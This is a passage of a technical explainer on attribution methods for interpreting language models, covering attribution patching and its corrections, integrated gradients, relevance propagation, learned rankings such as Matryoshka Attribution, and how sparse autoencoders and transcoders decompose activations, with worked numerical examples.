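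Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution. They call the product of gradient and activation, which estimates what a unit contributed, a global attribution. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, apply this distinction to dictionary features in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They recommend the gradient for finding features that could steer a model towards a given completion, and the product for finding features that caused it. They also suggest using the product on text that the model wrote. If someone else wrote the completion, the active units may explain why the model assigns it a high or low probability, but they didn't produce it.

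Gradient times activation is also better for comparing units because it doesn't depend on how a neuron is scaled. If we double a neuron's activation and halve its output vector, the model still computes the same thing, but the neuron's gradient halves. This would change a ranking by gradient but not a ranking by the product.

Plain gradient times activation assumes a baseline of zero, so an inactive unit always scores zero. A different baseline can give it a nonzero score. If a neuron usually has an activation of 2, but has an activation of 0 and a gradient of 0.5 on this prompt, its score relative to the average is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which means its inactivity lowered the log-probability by an estimated 1.

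### Which output to differentiate

In the toy model, the scores depend heavily on the choice of target. The table gives each coordinate's score with a zero baseline, followed by the true effect of ablating that coordinate.

| Target | First coordinate: score, true effect | Second coordinate: score, true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.044, 0.097 | 0.059, 0.172 |
| Probability | 0.043, 0.090 | 0.057, 0.153 |
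| Logit difference | 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0, 0.053 | 0, 0.113 |

The gradient score is exact for the logit difference here because the logit difference is a linear function of the activation. The effects of zeroing each coordinate separately also add up to the effect of zeroing both, which lowers the logit difference by 3.5. Zeroing both lowers the log-probability by 0.663, more than twice the sum of the two separate drops, so even perfect measurements of single units would not add up to the joint effect.

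Using the gradient of the loss instead does not avoid this problem. The usual training loss for a token is its negative log-probability, so its gradient has the same size and shrinks in the same way.

The flattening matters most when we average scores over prompts. With two tokens, every unit's log-probability gradient on a given prompt is scaled by the same factor, 1 − p, so the units rank the same as they do by logit difference. But this factor differs between prompts. A unit that adds 2 to the logit difference scores 1 on a prompt where the model gives the token a probability of 50%, and 0.02 where the probability is 99%, so the average mostly reflects the prompts on which the model is unsure.

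Dividing the gradient by 1 − p removes this factor and gives the gradient of log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the chosen token against all others together. The log-odds equal the logit difference when there are only two tokens, and they extend to a full vocabulary without requiring us to pick a token for comparison. They aren't quite linear, though, because the relative probabilities of the other tokens change as the activations change.

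The logit difference also has a weakness, which Nanda illustrates with IOI. Suppose the original prompt favours "Mary" by 3 and the contrasting prompt favours "John" by 3. A patch that destroyed all information about the names and left the two logits equal would move the difference from −3 to 0, so it would seem to recover half of the behaviour without carrying any information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. With gradients, this takes two backward passes, one for each logit.

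Scoring units by their effect on a single logit requires no rival output for comparison, but it also gives high scores to units that raise every logit equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, correct for this by subtracting a unit's average contribution to all outputs from its contribution to the chosen one.

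KL divergence, in the last row of the table, gives every unit a gradient score of zero. It measures how far the ablated model's whole distribution has moved from the original. It is zero for the intact model and can't be negative, so the intact model is at a minimum, where every derivative is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoided it for this reason in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Averaging gradients taken at points between the two prompts makes it usable, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes such a variant for questions with several acceptable answers.

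For longer answers, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) takes the model's answers to an arithmetic problem and to a version with the sign flipped, adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, and uses the difference between the sums as the target. This works like a logit difference through the first token where the answers differ. After that, the model predicts from different text for each answer, so the softmax terms no longer cancel and some of the flattening returns.

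The logit difference is the best default for a choice between two answers. Nanda recommends it for that case, and the correct token's logit or log-probability when there are many possible answers. Probability is a worse choice than any of these because its gradient is close to zero for both very unlikely and very likely tokens.

### From saliency maps to attribution patching

These scores began in image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) differentiated the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. The resulting saliency map shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly. They used the raw class score instead of the probability, partly because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

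In *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues reported that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improved these maps. They identified the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. In their 2017 paper, the user explicitly chooses the baseline, the reference value the input is compared with, to suit the question.

Nanda's attribution patching, which grew out of work at Anthropic in early 2022, applies the same arithmetic to a language model's internal activations and takes the baseline from a contrasting prompt. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its estimates agreed well with activation patching for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poorly for the first MLP and the whole residual stream, where a patch changes a lot at once.

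Because the estimate is linear, an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, but scores from different layers do not add up in this way. In the "Nobel" example, the head and the neuron each score 2 with a zero baseline, but the logit is only 2, because both scores include the same contribution, measured at different points on its way to the output.

### Scoring the connections between units

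A high score for a head doesn't show which later units use its output. To find out, we can score connections, which researchers call edges. The input to a later unit is a sum of the outputs of earlier ones, so a connection from A to B is the part of B's input that comes from A. Patching it changes A's output as B receives it and leaves everything else that reads from A alone. The score is

(A's output − its baseline) · (gradient with respect to B's input)

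One backward pass is still enough because all connections into B share one gradient. B's input is a plain sum, so a small change to it has the same effect whichever earlier unit it came from. In the "Nobel" circuit, the connection from the head to the neuron scores 2 and the head's direct connection to the logit scores 0, and these add up to the head's score.

The saving is larger for connections than for units because connections are far more numerous. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, but 32,491 connections. This count includes connections from the embedding and to the logits, and it treats the three inputs of each head separately (two set its attention weights and one supplies what it copies).

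Syed and colleagues named this method edge attribution patching and compared it with ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by testing connections one at a time with activation patching. They used three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand: IOI, choosing a year later than one in the prompt, and completing the documentation of a Python function. They measured how well each method recovered the connections in the published circuit by the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of the circuit's connections that a method finds against the share of other connections it wrongly includes, as the threshold varies.

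Edge attribution patching had the largest area under the curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. Overall, edge attribution patching, the gradient method, did better and used a small fraction of the computation.

It succeeded even though its scores were inaccurate estimates of the effects of patching. On the Python task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as those effects on average. This comparison only required the scores to separate important connections from unimportant ones, which they can do even when their sizes are wrong. The published circuits used as the correct answers are also imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest combining the methods, using gradients to discard most connections and ACDC to test the rest, which improved the results on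 the Python task.

The overestimates also show that choosing a good target doesn't remove all the error. In the toy model, the softmax made the log-probability scores too low, and switching to the logit difference made them exact. Syed and colleagues already used task-specific targets, including a logit difference for the Python task. A logit difference removes the softmax from the calculation, but attention, MLPs and layer normalisation still lie between a unit and the logits. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the remaining error to these later parts of the network.

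## Where the gradient misleads and how it is corrected

Attribution patching treats the model's response to an ablation as linear. Its estimates are inaccurate when the response is nonlinear between the original activation and the baseline, and each correction accounts for only some kinds of nonlinearity.

### Flat regions

A gradient taken where a curve is flat misses a steep drop further along. This is common in attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights. Suppose there are two positions and the first scores 6 higher than the second. Its weight is 0.9975, and the slope of the softmax there is only 0.0025. On a contrasting prompt the query is different, and the first position scores 2 lower than the second, so the score difference changes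 by 8. The gradient predicts that patching in this query will reduce the first position's weight by 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, but the weight actually falls by 0.88.

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching overlooked many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B for this reason. Their improved method, AtP*, computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

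score of a query = (patched attention weights − original weights) · (gradient with respect to the weights)

In the example, the correction replaces the predicted change of −0.02 with the true change of −0.88. Recomputing the attention weights for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

That fix only covers a bend directly after the unit. Integrated gradients can handle bends anywhere between the unit and the output, by averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline a₀ to the activation a:

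score = (a − a₀) · ∫₀¹ ∇m(a₀ + α(a − a₀)) dα

The toy model's second coordinate had a log-probability score of 0.059, but zeroing it lowered the log-probability by 0.172. To apply integrated gradients, we hold the first coordinate at 3 and move the second from 0 to 1. The gradient falls from 0.365 to 0.059, and its average is 0.172. This matches the effect of zeroing because the integral of a derivative is the total change in the function.

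Researchers replace the integral with an average over a few evenly spaced points, usually including the original activation but not the baseline. In the toy model, one point gives the plain score of 0.059, five give 0.143 and ten give 0.157. All three scores are too low because each point lies at the flatter end of its interval. Five points at the midpoints of their intervals would give 0.171.

The scores also depend on the path. If both coordinates move together from (0, 0) to (3, 1), their scores are 0.284 and 0.379. These add up to 0.663, the effect of zeroing both, so this path has the conservation property. But neither score is the effect of zeroing that coordinate alone, which the first path measures as 0.097 for the first coordinate and 0.172 for the second.

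The activations inside a language model can be moved one layer at a time, but this takes more compute the deeper the model is. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces a method for scoring connections that takes less compute, called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The method blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and runs the model on the blend, so that all the activations change with the input. It averages the gradient over five blends and multiplies the average by the total change in the earlier unit's output.

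Arora and colleagues point out in their study of neuron circuits that, strictly speaking, each gradient should be multiplied by the activation's change over that step, because activations may change unevenly even though the embeddings move evenly. This stricter version, called conductance, makes little practical difference. In the tests for *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues found an average CPR of 0.83 for conductance and 0.82 for the simpler formula.

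Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with plain edge attribution patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, naming the country of a capital and matching a verb to its subject. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful on every task and more faithful on several, although circuits built from exact patching effects were sometimes more faithful still. Both gradient methods found circuits that overlapped heavily with those researchers had worked out by hand, so the difference in faithfulness was not visible from overlap, the measure Syed and colleagues used.

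Five blends are sometimes too few. When Arora and colleagues scored whole heads and MLP blocks on MIB, using ten blends instead of five raised the average CPR from 0.82 to 1.30, and using thirty brought no further gain. On IOI in Qwen 2.5, five blends gave 0.25, no better than a random ranking, and ten gave 1.37. Scores for connections changed less, averaging 1.56 with five blends and 1.61 with ten. A variant called expected gradients takes one gradient per prompt pair, at a random point on the path, and relies on averaging over many pairs. It scored 1.31 on whole heads and blocks, as good as ten blends with a tenth of the computation per pair.

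### Effects that cancel

A unit can raise the output directly and lower it through a later layer. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, so ablating it changes the output by 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the two effects almost cancel and the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP* also includes GradDrop, a procedure that breaks up the cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. Suppose the model has ten layers and the indirect effect runs through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives a score of 1.00, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. GradDrop divides the sum by nine instead of ten, to make up for the zero, and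 gets 1.08 / 9 = 0.12. This is close to 0.10 only by chance, since the same unit would score 0.26 in a five-layer model. But GradDrop makes researchers less likely to overlook the unit, which matters more than an exact score if they are going to patch the top-ranked units anyway.

Kramár and colleagues looked at three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in. GradDrop moved all three far up the ranking. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, a sign of cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

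Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP* for a single pair of prompts, but for many pairs they recommend only the softmax correction for attention units and plain attribution patching for neurons. To check for anything still missed, they patch random subsets of the low-ranked units and use the results to put an upper bound on the largest effect among them.

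AtP* reduced the number of patches needed to find the most important units in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues tested only whether it ranked the units well, so their results don't show how closely its scores match the size of the patching effects.

### Noise in deep networks

Small errors can also compound with depth. Along a path through 30 blocks, a slope that is 5% too steep at each block makes the estimate 4.3 times too large. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a steadier quantity from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining image classifiers. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats some of the model's internal multipliers as constants.

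Layer normalisation can make gradient scores misleading because the number it divides by changes with its input. Doubling the last vector in the residual stream also doubles this divisor, so the normalised vector stays the same and the gradient in that direction is zero. With a zero baseline, gradient times activation therefore gives the whole vector a score of 0, even though the prediction depends on it entirely. Holding the divisor constant when computing the gradient restores the score.

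The second is the multiplier inside the activation function. SiLU, a common choice, multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = −1.278 the function reaches its minimum of −0.278, where the gradient is 0, so the input's score is also 0. If we freeze σ(x) at 0.218, the score is 0.218 × (−1.278) = −0.278, which matches the input's actual effect relative to a baseline of 0. The rule is less accurate with other baselines. If x is 2 on the contrasting prompt, the true difference is −2.04 and the frozen multiplier gives −0.71, though the ordinary gradient gives 0.

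Products need a different rule. Many recent models have MLPs that multiply two quantities computed from the same input. If these are 3x and 2x, the product is 6x². At x = 1, the product is 6 but its derivative is 12, so gradient times activation counts the contribution twice. The half rule corrects this by dividing the gradient by 2 at every such product. Arora and colleagues show that if the attention weights are frozen as well, the scores satisfy conservation with a single backward pass, whereas integrated gradients would need several passes.

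Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with measured patching effects on 100 IOI prompts. The table gives the correlations for four of their eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
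| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already very accurate. The improvement was large for MLPs and the residual stream, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. But the correlations in Qwen2 7B, the largest model, were still mediocre. These are also Pearson correlations, which would be perfect even if every score were double what it should be.

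In these runs, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not freeze the attention weights, although relevance propagation has a rule for doing so. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Arora and colleagues measured a CPR of 0.25 for RelP with frozen weights, the same as a random ranking, and 1.41 without freezing. Freezing the weights removes queries and keys from the calculation, so a head that influences where a later head attends gets no credit for that influence. The hand-derived IOI circuit includes several such heads.

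### Attention that repairs itself

In the earlier attention head example, neither the gradient nor single ablations assigned any credit to two raw scores that could substitute for each other. Edin and colleagues designed GIM (gradient interaction modifications) to recover some of this credit. GIM runs the model normally, but for the backward pass it recomputes the softmax with all raw scores divided by 2, which makes the attention weights more even.

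If the three positions in that example, with values of 1, 1 and 0, have raw scores of 5, 5 and 0, their weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the derivative of the head's output with respect to the first score is 0.0017. Halving the scores changes the weights to 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. The derivative rises almost sixfold, to 0.0095, because the position with the different value gets more weight. That is still tiny compared with the effect of removing the first two scores together, which would take the output from nearly 1 to 0. GIM also freezes the normalisation divisor, and it applies the half rule in the MLP and to the two products inside attention (queries with keys, and weights with values).

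Agreement with single-unit patching would be a poor test of GIM, because patching one score at a time misses the same effect. Edin and colleagues instead removed parts cumulatively, first the highest-ranked, which should change the output a lot, and then the lowest-ranked, which should change it little. They report that GIM outperformed other gradient methods, including integrated gradients and the softmax correction from AtP*, on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters. The only justification for dividing by 2 is that it worked well on two datasets with one of the Gemma models.

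### How the methods rank on MIB

Arora and colleagues tested most of these methods on the same twelve combinations of model and task in MIB. The table shows the average CPR on the validation set when the units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. AttnLRP, another form of relevance propagation, keeps the gradient through the softmax and applies the half rule to the products inside attention.

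| Method | Average CPR | Backward passes per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 0.46 | 1 |
| RelP, attention weights frozen | 0.72 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 | 5 |
| RelP, attention weights not frozen | 0.85 | 1 |
| Exact patching, one unit at a time | 1.15 | 0 (one forward pass per unit) |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 10 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 1 |
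| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 1 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 1 |

Four of the corrected gradient methods have nearly the same CPR, around 1.3, so there is little reason to use ten points per prompt pair. They also score higher than exact patching, which attribution patching was meant to approximate, probably because CPR depends on ablating many units together.

AtP* barely differed from uncorrected attribution patching on MIB. In the eight combinations where Arora and colleagues ran both methods, the CPRs were never more than 0.03 apart. One likely reason is that MIB scores whole heads, while the softmax correction is meant for scoring queries and keys separately.

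The corrections also seem to matter less for connections. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found an average CMD (lower is better) of 0.08 for both RelP and plain edge attribution patching, and 0.10 for EAP-IG.

### Learning the ranking

Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, trains the scores on the job that CPR tests. Every unit starts with a score of 0. Each training step picks a prompt pair and a random circuit size k, and gives every unit a mask between 0 and 1:

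mask = σ(score + c)

The constant c is the value that makes the masks add up to k. A unit with a mask of 0.8 outputs 80% of its own value plus 20% of its value on the contrasting prompt. The method runs the model with these mixed values, measures the logit difference and changes the scores in the direction that increases that difference.

Suppose four units have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. For k = 2 their masks are 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18, and for k = 1 they are 0.53, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.05. Increasing k raises every mask without changing their order, so each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones. Earlier mask-learning methods had to add a penalty to keep circuits small and train a new mask for every size.

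The link with gradient scores comes from the first step. All N units still have a score of 0, so they all have the same mask, t = k/N. Raising one unit's mask moves its activation from the baseline a₀ towards its own value a, which changes the output at the rate

x = (a − a₀) · (gradient with respect to the unit)

This is the attribution patching score, computed on a partly ablated model. A mask changes with its score at the rate t(1 − t), and c then shifts to keep the total at k, which takes a little from every unit. The first update to a unit's score is therefore proportional to

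t(1 − t) × (x − average x over all units)

Subtracting the average does not affect the ranking. Because k is random, the expected update averages x over values of t between 0 and 1, which trace the path from the fully ablated model to the intact one. So the first step amounts to integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path.

This holds for plain gradient descent. Arora and colleagues normally used Adam, which rescales each update. With Adam's usual settings, the first step keeps little more than the gradient's sign. The two optimisers reached nearly the same CPR on whole heads and MLP blocks.

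After the first step, the scores differ between units, and the method does more than integrated gradients. It computes each gradient with the low-ranked units mostly ablated, so a unit's score reflects what it adds to the circuit it would belong to. The factor that was t(1 − t) also becomes specific to each unit and is largest for masks near 0.5, so training concentrates on units not yet clearly in or out of the circuit. Without this training, the average CPR falls from 2.06 to 1.33, about the same as for expected gradients.

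The leaderboard result of 5.6 against 1.95 is for connections on MIB's private test set, and the lead over the runner-up ranged from 46% to 343% across combinations of model and task. A score so far above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, not that they match the model's behaviour three times as well. Training maximises the logit difference, so it rewards leaving out connections that lower it.

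Matryoshka Attribution's large lead on CPR does not extend to compactness, which ignores overshooting and gives small circuits more weight. For connections on the validation set, the method averaged 0.83 and EAP-IG 0.93. Training on small circuits more often brought it roughly level with EAP-IG and lowered CPR only slightly. For whole heads and MLP blocks, it scored 0.48, against 0.47 for integrated gradients with ten points. Researchers who want the smallest circuit that still gets the answer right therefore have less reason to switch to it.

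The method takes little compute for one that involves training. It used 500 backward passes per task for whole units and 5,000 for connections, while exact patching of whole units took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes. However, it requires tuning the learning rate, and it produces one ranking for a whole task rather than explaining a single prediction. The ranking can also depend on the random seed. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of CPR was below 0.04 in nine of the twelve combinations, but it was 0.43 on the harder science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where the mean was 2.50.

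### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that a large class of attribution scores, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at a certain kind of question. The argument has four premises:

1. The scores satisfy conservation (which Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness), so they add up to the output at the actual activations minus the output at the baseline.
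2. The scores are linear. If the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each unit, a unit gets the score it would get if its own term were the whole output.
3. The question is about local behaviour, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a unit's activation increased slightly.
4. The model could be any of a wide range of functions, as neural networks can.

The problem appears in a model with one unit, whose activation a is 0 at the baseline and 1 on the actual input. The models m(a) = a and m(a) = 3a − 2a² both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual activation, so conservation forces a score of 1 in both. But if the activation increases to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.88, so we can't tell from the score which way the output will move. Linearity extends this to many units, because we can swap the function for any one unit without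 changing the scores of the others.

These scores are still useful despite the theorem, because in both models a score of 1 is exactly the effect of ablating the unit. The plain gradient lacks conservation but gives the correct local effect, which is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second. It would be a mistake to use integrated gradients to predict the effects of small changes, for instance when choosing a unit to steer.

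Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution, because its scores meet neither of the first two premises. Adding 5 to every score lowers c by 5 and leaves every mask unchanged, so the sum of the scores carries no information about the output. Linearity fails because the mask of a unit on its own always equals k, whatever its score. Its score would therefore stay at 0, and linearity would then require every score in a larger model to be 0 too.

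This is correct, but it is a weak defence on its own, since the theorem doesn't apply to random scores either, for the same reason. Arora and colleagues rely more on a second argument, that Matryoshka Attribution optimises directly for the task at hand, as Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend. However, that task is keeping the model's behaviour intact while other units are ablated. The method's results on MIB are good evidence that it does this well, but they don't show that it can predict how the output responds to a small change in one unit.

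## How activation dictionaries decompose an activation

Gradient methods can score any unit, including the learned directions of an activation dictionary, which researchers hope are easier to interpret than neurons.

### Encoding, selecting and decoding

A sparse autoencoder works on activations from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Its first half, the encoder, has a vector eᵢ for each feature and uses it to compute a score from the activation x:

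scoreᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

where b and cᵢ are learned constants. A selection rule then sets most of the scores to zero. The numbers that remain are the coefficients zᵢ of the active features. The second half, the decoder, has a direction dᵢ for each feature and adds up the active ones:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

The sum x̂ is the reconstruction, and x − x̂ is the error term. A dictionary usually has far more features than the activation has dimensions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

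Suppose the encoder gives four features scores of 2.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5. Three common selection rules give different coefficients:

| Rule | Scores it keeps | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All positive scores | 2.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 1 | The k highest scores | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds of 0.5 | Scores above the feature's own threshold | 2.0, 0.6, 0, 0 |

Early SAEs used ReLU. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

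‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

The penalty also shrinks the coefficients it doesn't set to zero. If a single feature should have a coefficient of 2 and λ is 0.4, the loss is (2 − z)² + 0.4z, which is lowest at z = 1.8. Gradient times activation would then give this feature 10% too little credit, and the rest would go to the error term.

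TopK needs no penalty because k fixes the number of active features. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which penalises the number of active features instead of the size of their coefficients. That number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one. Both rules avoid shrinking the coefficients.

Many features in a large dictionary stop activating during training, or "die". Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary, partly by adding a second loss that trains the dead features to reconstruct what the live features fail to reconstruct.

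### The objective never mentions the prediction

These losses include no term for the next token or any later layer of the model. An SAE is trained to reproduce activations, and errors of the same length incur the same penalty whatever their direction.

In the toy model from the first section, the activation is (3, 1), the weights are (0.5, 2) and the logit difference is 3.5. Suppose a dictionary has the two axes as its directions and may use only one of them at a time. These are the options:

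| Feature used | Error term | Error's share of squared length | Error's share of logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | (0, 1) | 1/10 = 10% | 2/3.5 = 57% |
| Second axis | (3, 0) | 9/10 = 90% | 1.5/3.5 = 43% |

The first axis scores much better on the training objective, although choosing it loses more of what determines the answer. Real SAEs use dozens of features per token, so omitting one rarely matters this much. But the same problem can occur wherever later layers are sensitive to a direction in which the activations vary little. For this reason, some newer dictionaries are trained with an objective that includes gradient information.

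### Transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP's output describes the result of the MLP's computation but not how the MLP produced it. To find which earlier features produced an output feature, a researcher would have to work back through a very large number of nonlinear neurons.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda avoid this in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024). A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to match the MLP's output:

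‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

It therefore stands in for the whole MLP, with a wider hidden layer in which few units are active. This makes connections between features easy to calculate. Leaving aside attention and normalisation, an earlier feature i adds

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the score of a later feature j. The first factor depends on the prompt and the second is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

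*Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, uses cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with these features to get a simplified model whose steps they could trace.

A replacement can match a layer's output while computing it differently. Suppose a model's first MLP turns property A into property B, and its second turns B into C. Separate transcoders for each layer need two active features to reproduce this, but a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature that detects A and writes both B and C. The sparsity penalty favours the single feature, but the resulting circuit shows A causing C directly, which wrongly implies that removing B would leave C unchanged. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*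 demonstrates this problem in a small model with a known algorithm, and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

### Labelling features

Training does not label the features it produces, so researchers usually collect passages on which a feature activates and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They then test the description by having the model use it to predict the feature's activations on other passages. Cunningham and colleagues scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

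The scores vary widely between features. Among the first five features in one of their dictionaries, a label about the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one about "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. A label can also score well even though it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" scored well. The scoring method mostly rewarded the explanation for covering the cases where the feature activated, and did little to penalise it for also covering cases where the feature did not.

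These labels describe when a feature activates, not what it does, which is their main limitation for attribution. The label "apostrophes" would fit the apostrophe feature from the first section, but it would omit that the feature raises the logit for a following "s". Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features' advantage in label scores almost disappeared in the final layer. They suggest that late features may be best explained by their effects on the output, which the labelling model was not given.

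Shu and colleagues distinguish input-based explanations from output-based ones. A simple output-based explanation lists the tokens whose unembedding columns align best with the feature's direction, but this covers only direct effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work suggesting that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature can be used to steer behaviour.

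### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, one general feature may split into several narrow ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Cunningham and colleagues found at least three apostrophe features, including one for contractions such as "I'll" and another for "don't" and "won't".

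Splitting can make an important concept look unimportant. If a concept adds 1 to the logit difference on every prompt, but the dictionary splits it into ten narrow features that each cover a tenth of the prompts, each feature's average score is only 0.1.

Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead. *Tree SAE* describes a feature for female names that activates on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has its own feature.

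Shi and colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "female name" along w₁ and whatever is specific to "Lily" along w₂, where the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation is w₁ for "Mary" and w₁ + w₂ for "Lily". A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs two coefficients of 1 on "Lily", so the penalty is 2λ. If the second feature points along w₁ + w₂, it can reconstruct "Lily" by itself with a coefficient of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The "female name" feature is then inactive on "Lily" and gets a score of zero, even if the model uses w₁ to predict "she" after "Lily".

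In one set of dictionaries, Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Researchers measure absorption against a direction they have fitted to a human category, such as words that start with S. The model may not represent that category as one unit, so a dictionary that does not match the category could still describe the model correctly.

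Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known remedy. Like Matryoshka Attribution, they use nested sets, but here each set of features, from smallest to largest, must reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest set has no room for a "Lily" feature, so its "female name" feature has to cover "Lily" too. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that absorption became clearly worse with dictionary size for every design except this one, where it worsened only slightly. *C²R* (2026) traces both problems to the usual objective, which measures sparsity separately for each input, and adds a term that encourages the SAE to choose features consistently across inputs. It reports less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction.

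### Features that change between runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

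The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing a given number of stable features from the reconstruction increased next-token loss far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features activate less often. Labels for unstable features also tended to describe superficial patterns, and 38.9% contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features. Instability is therefore less of a concern for the average prediction, but a rare feature could still determine a particular one.

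Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, but each SAE divided that region differently. An attribution to one of these features would therefore be hard to reproduce, even if the total attribution for the region were stable.

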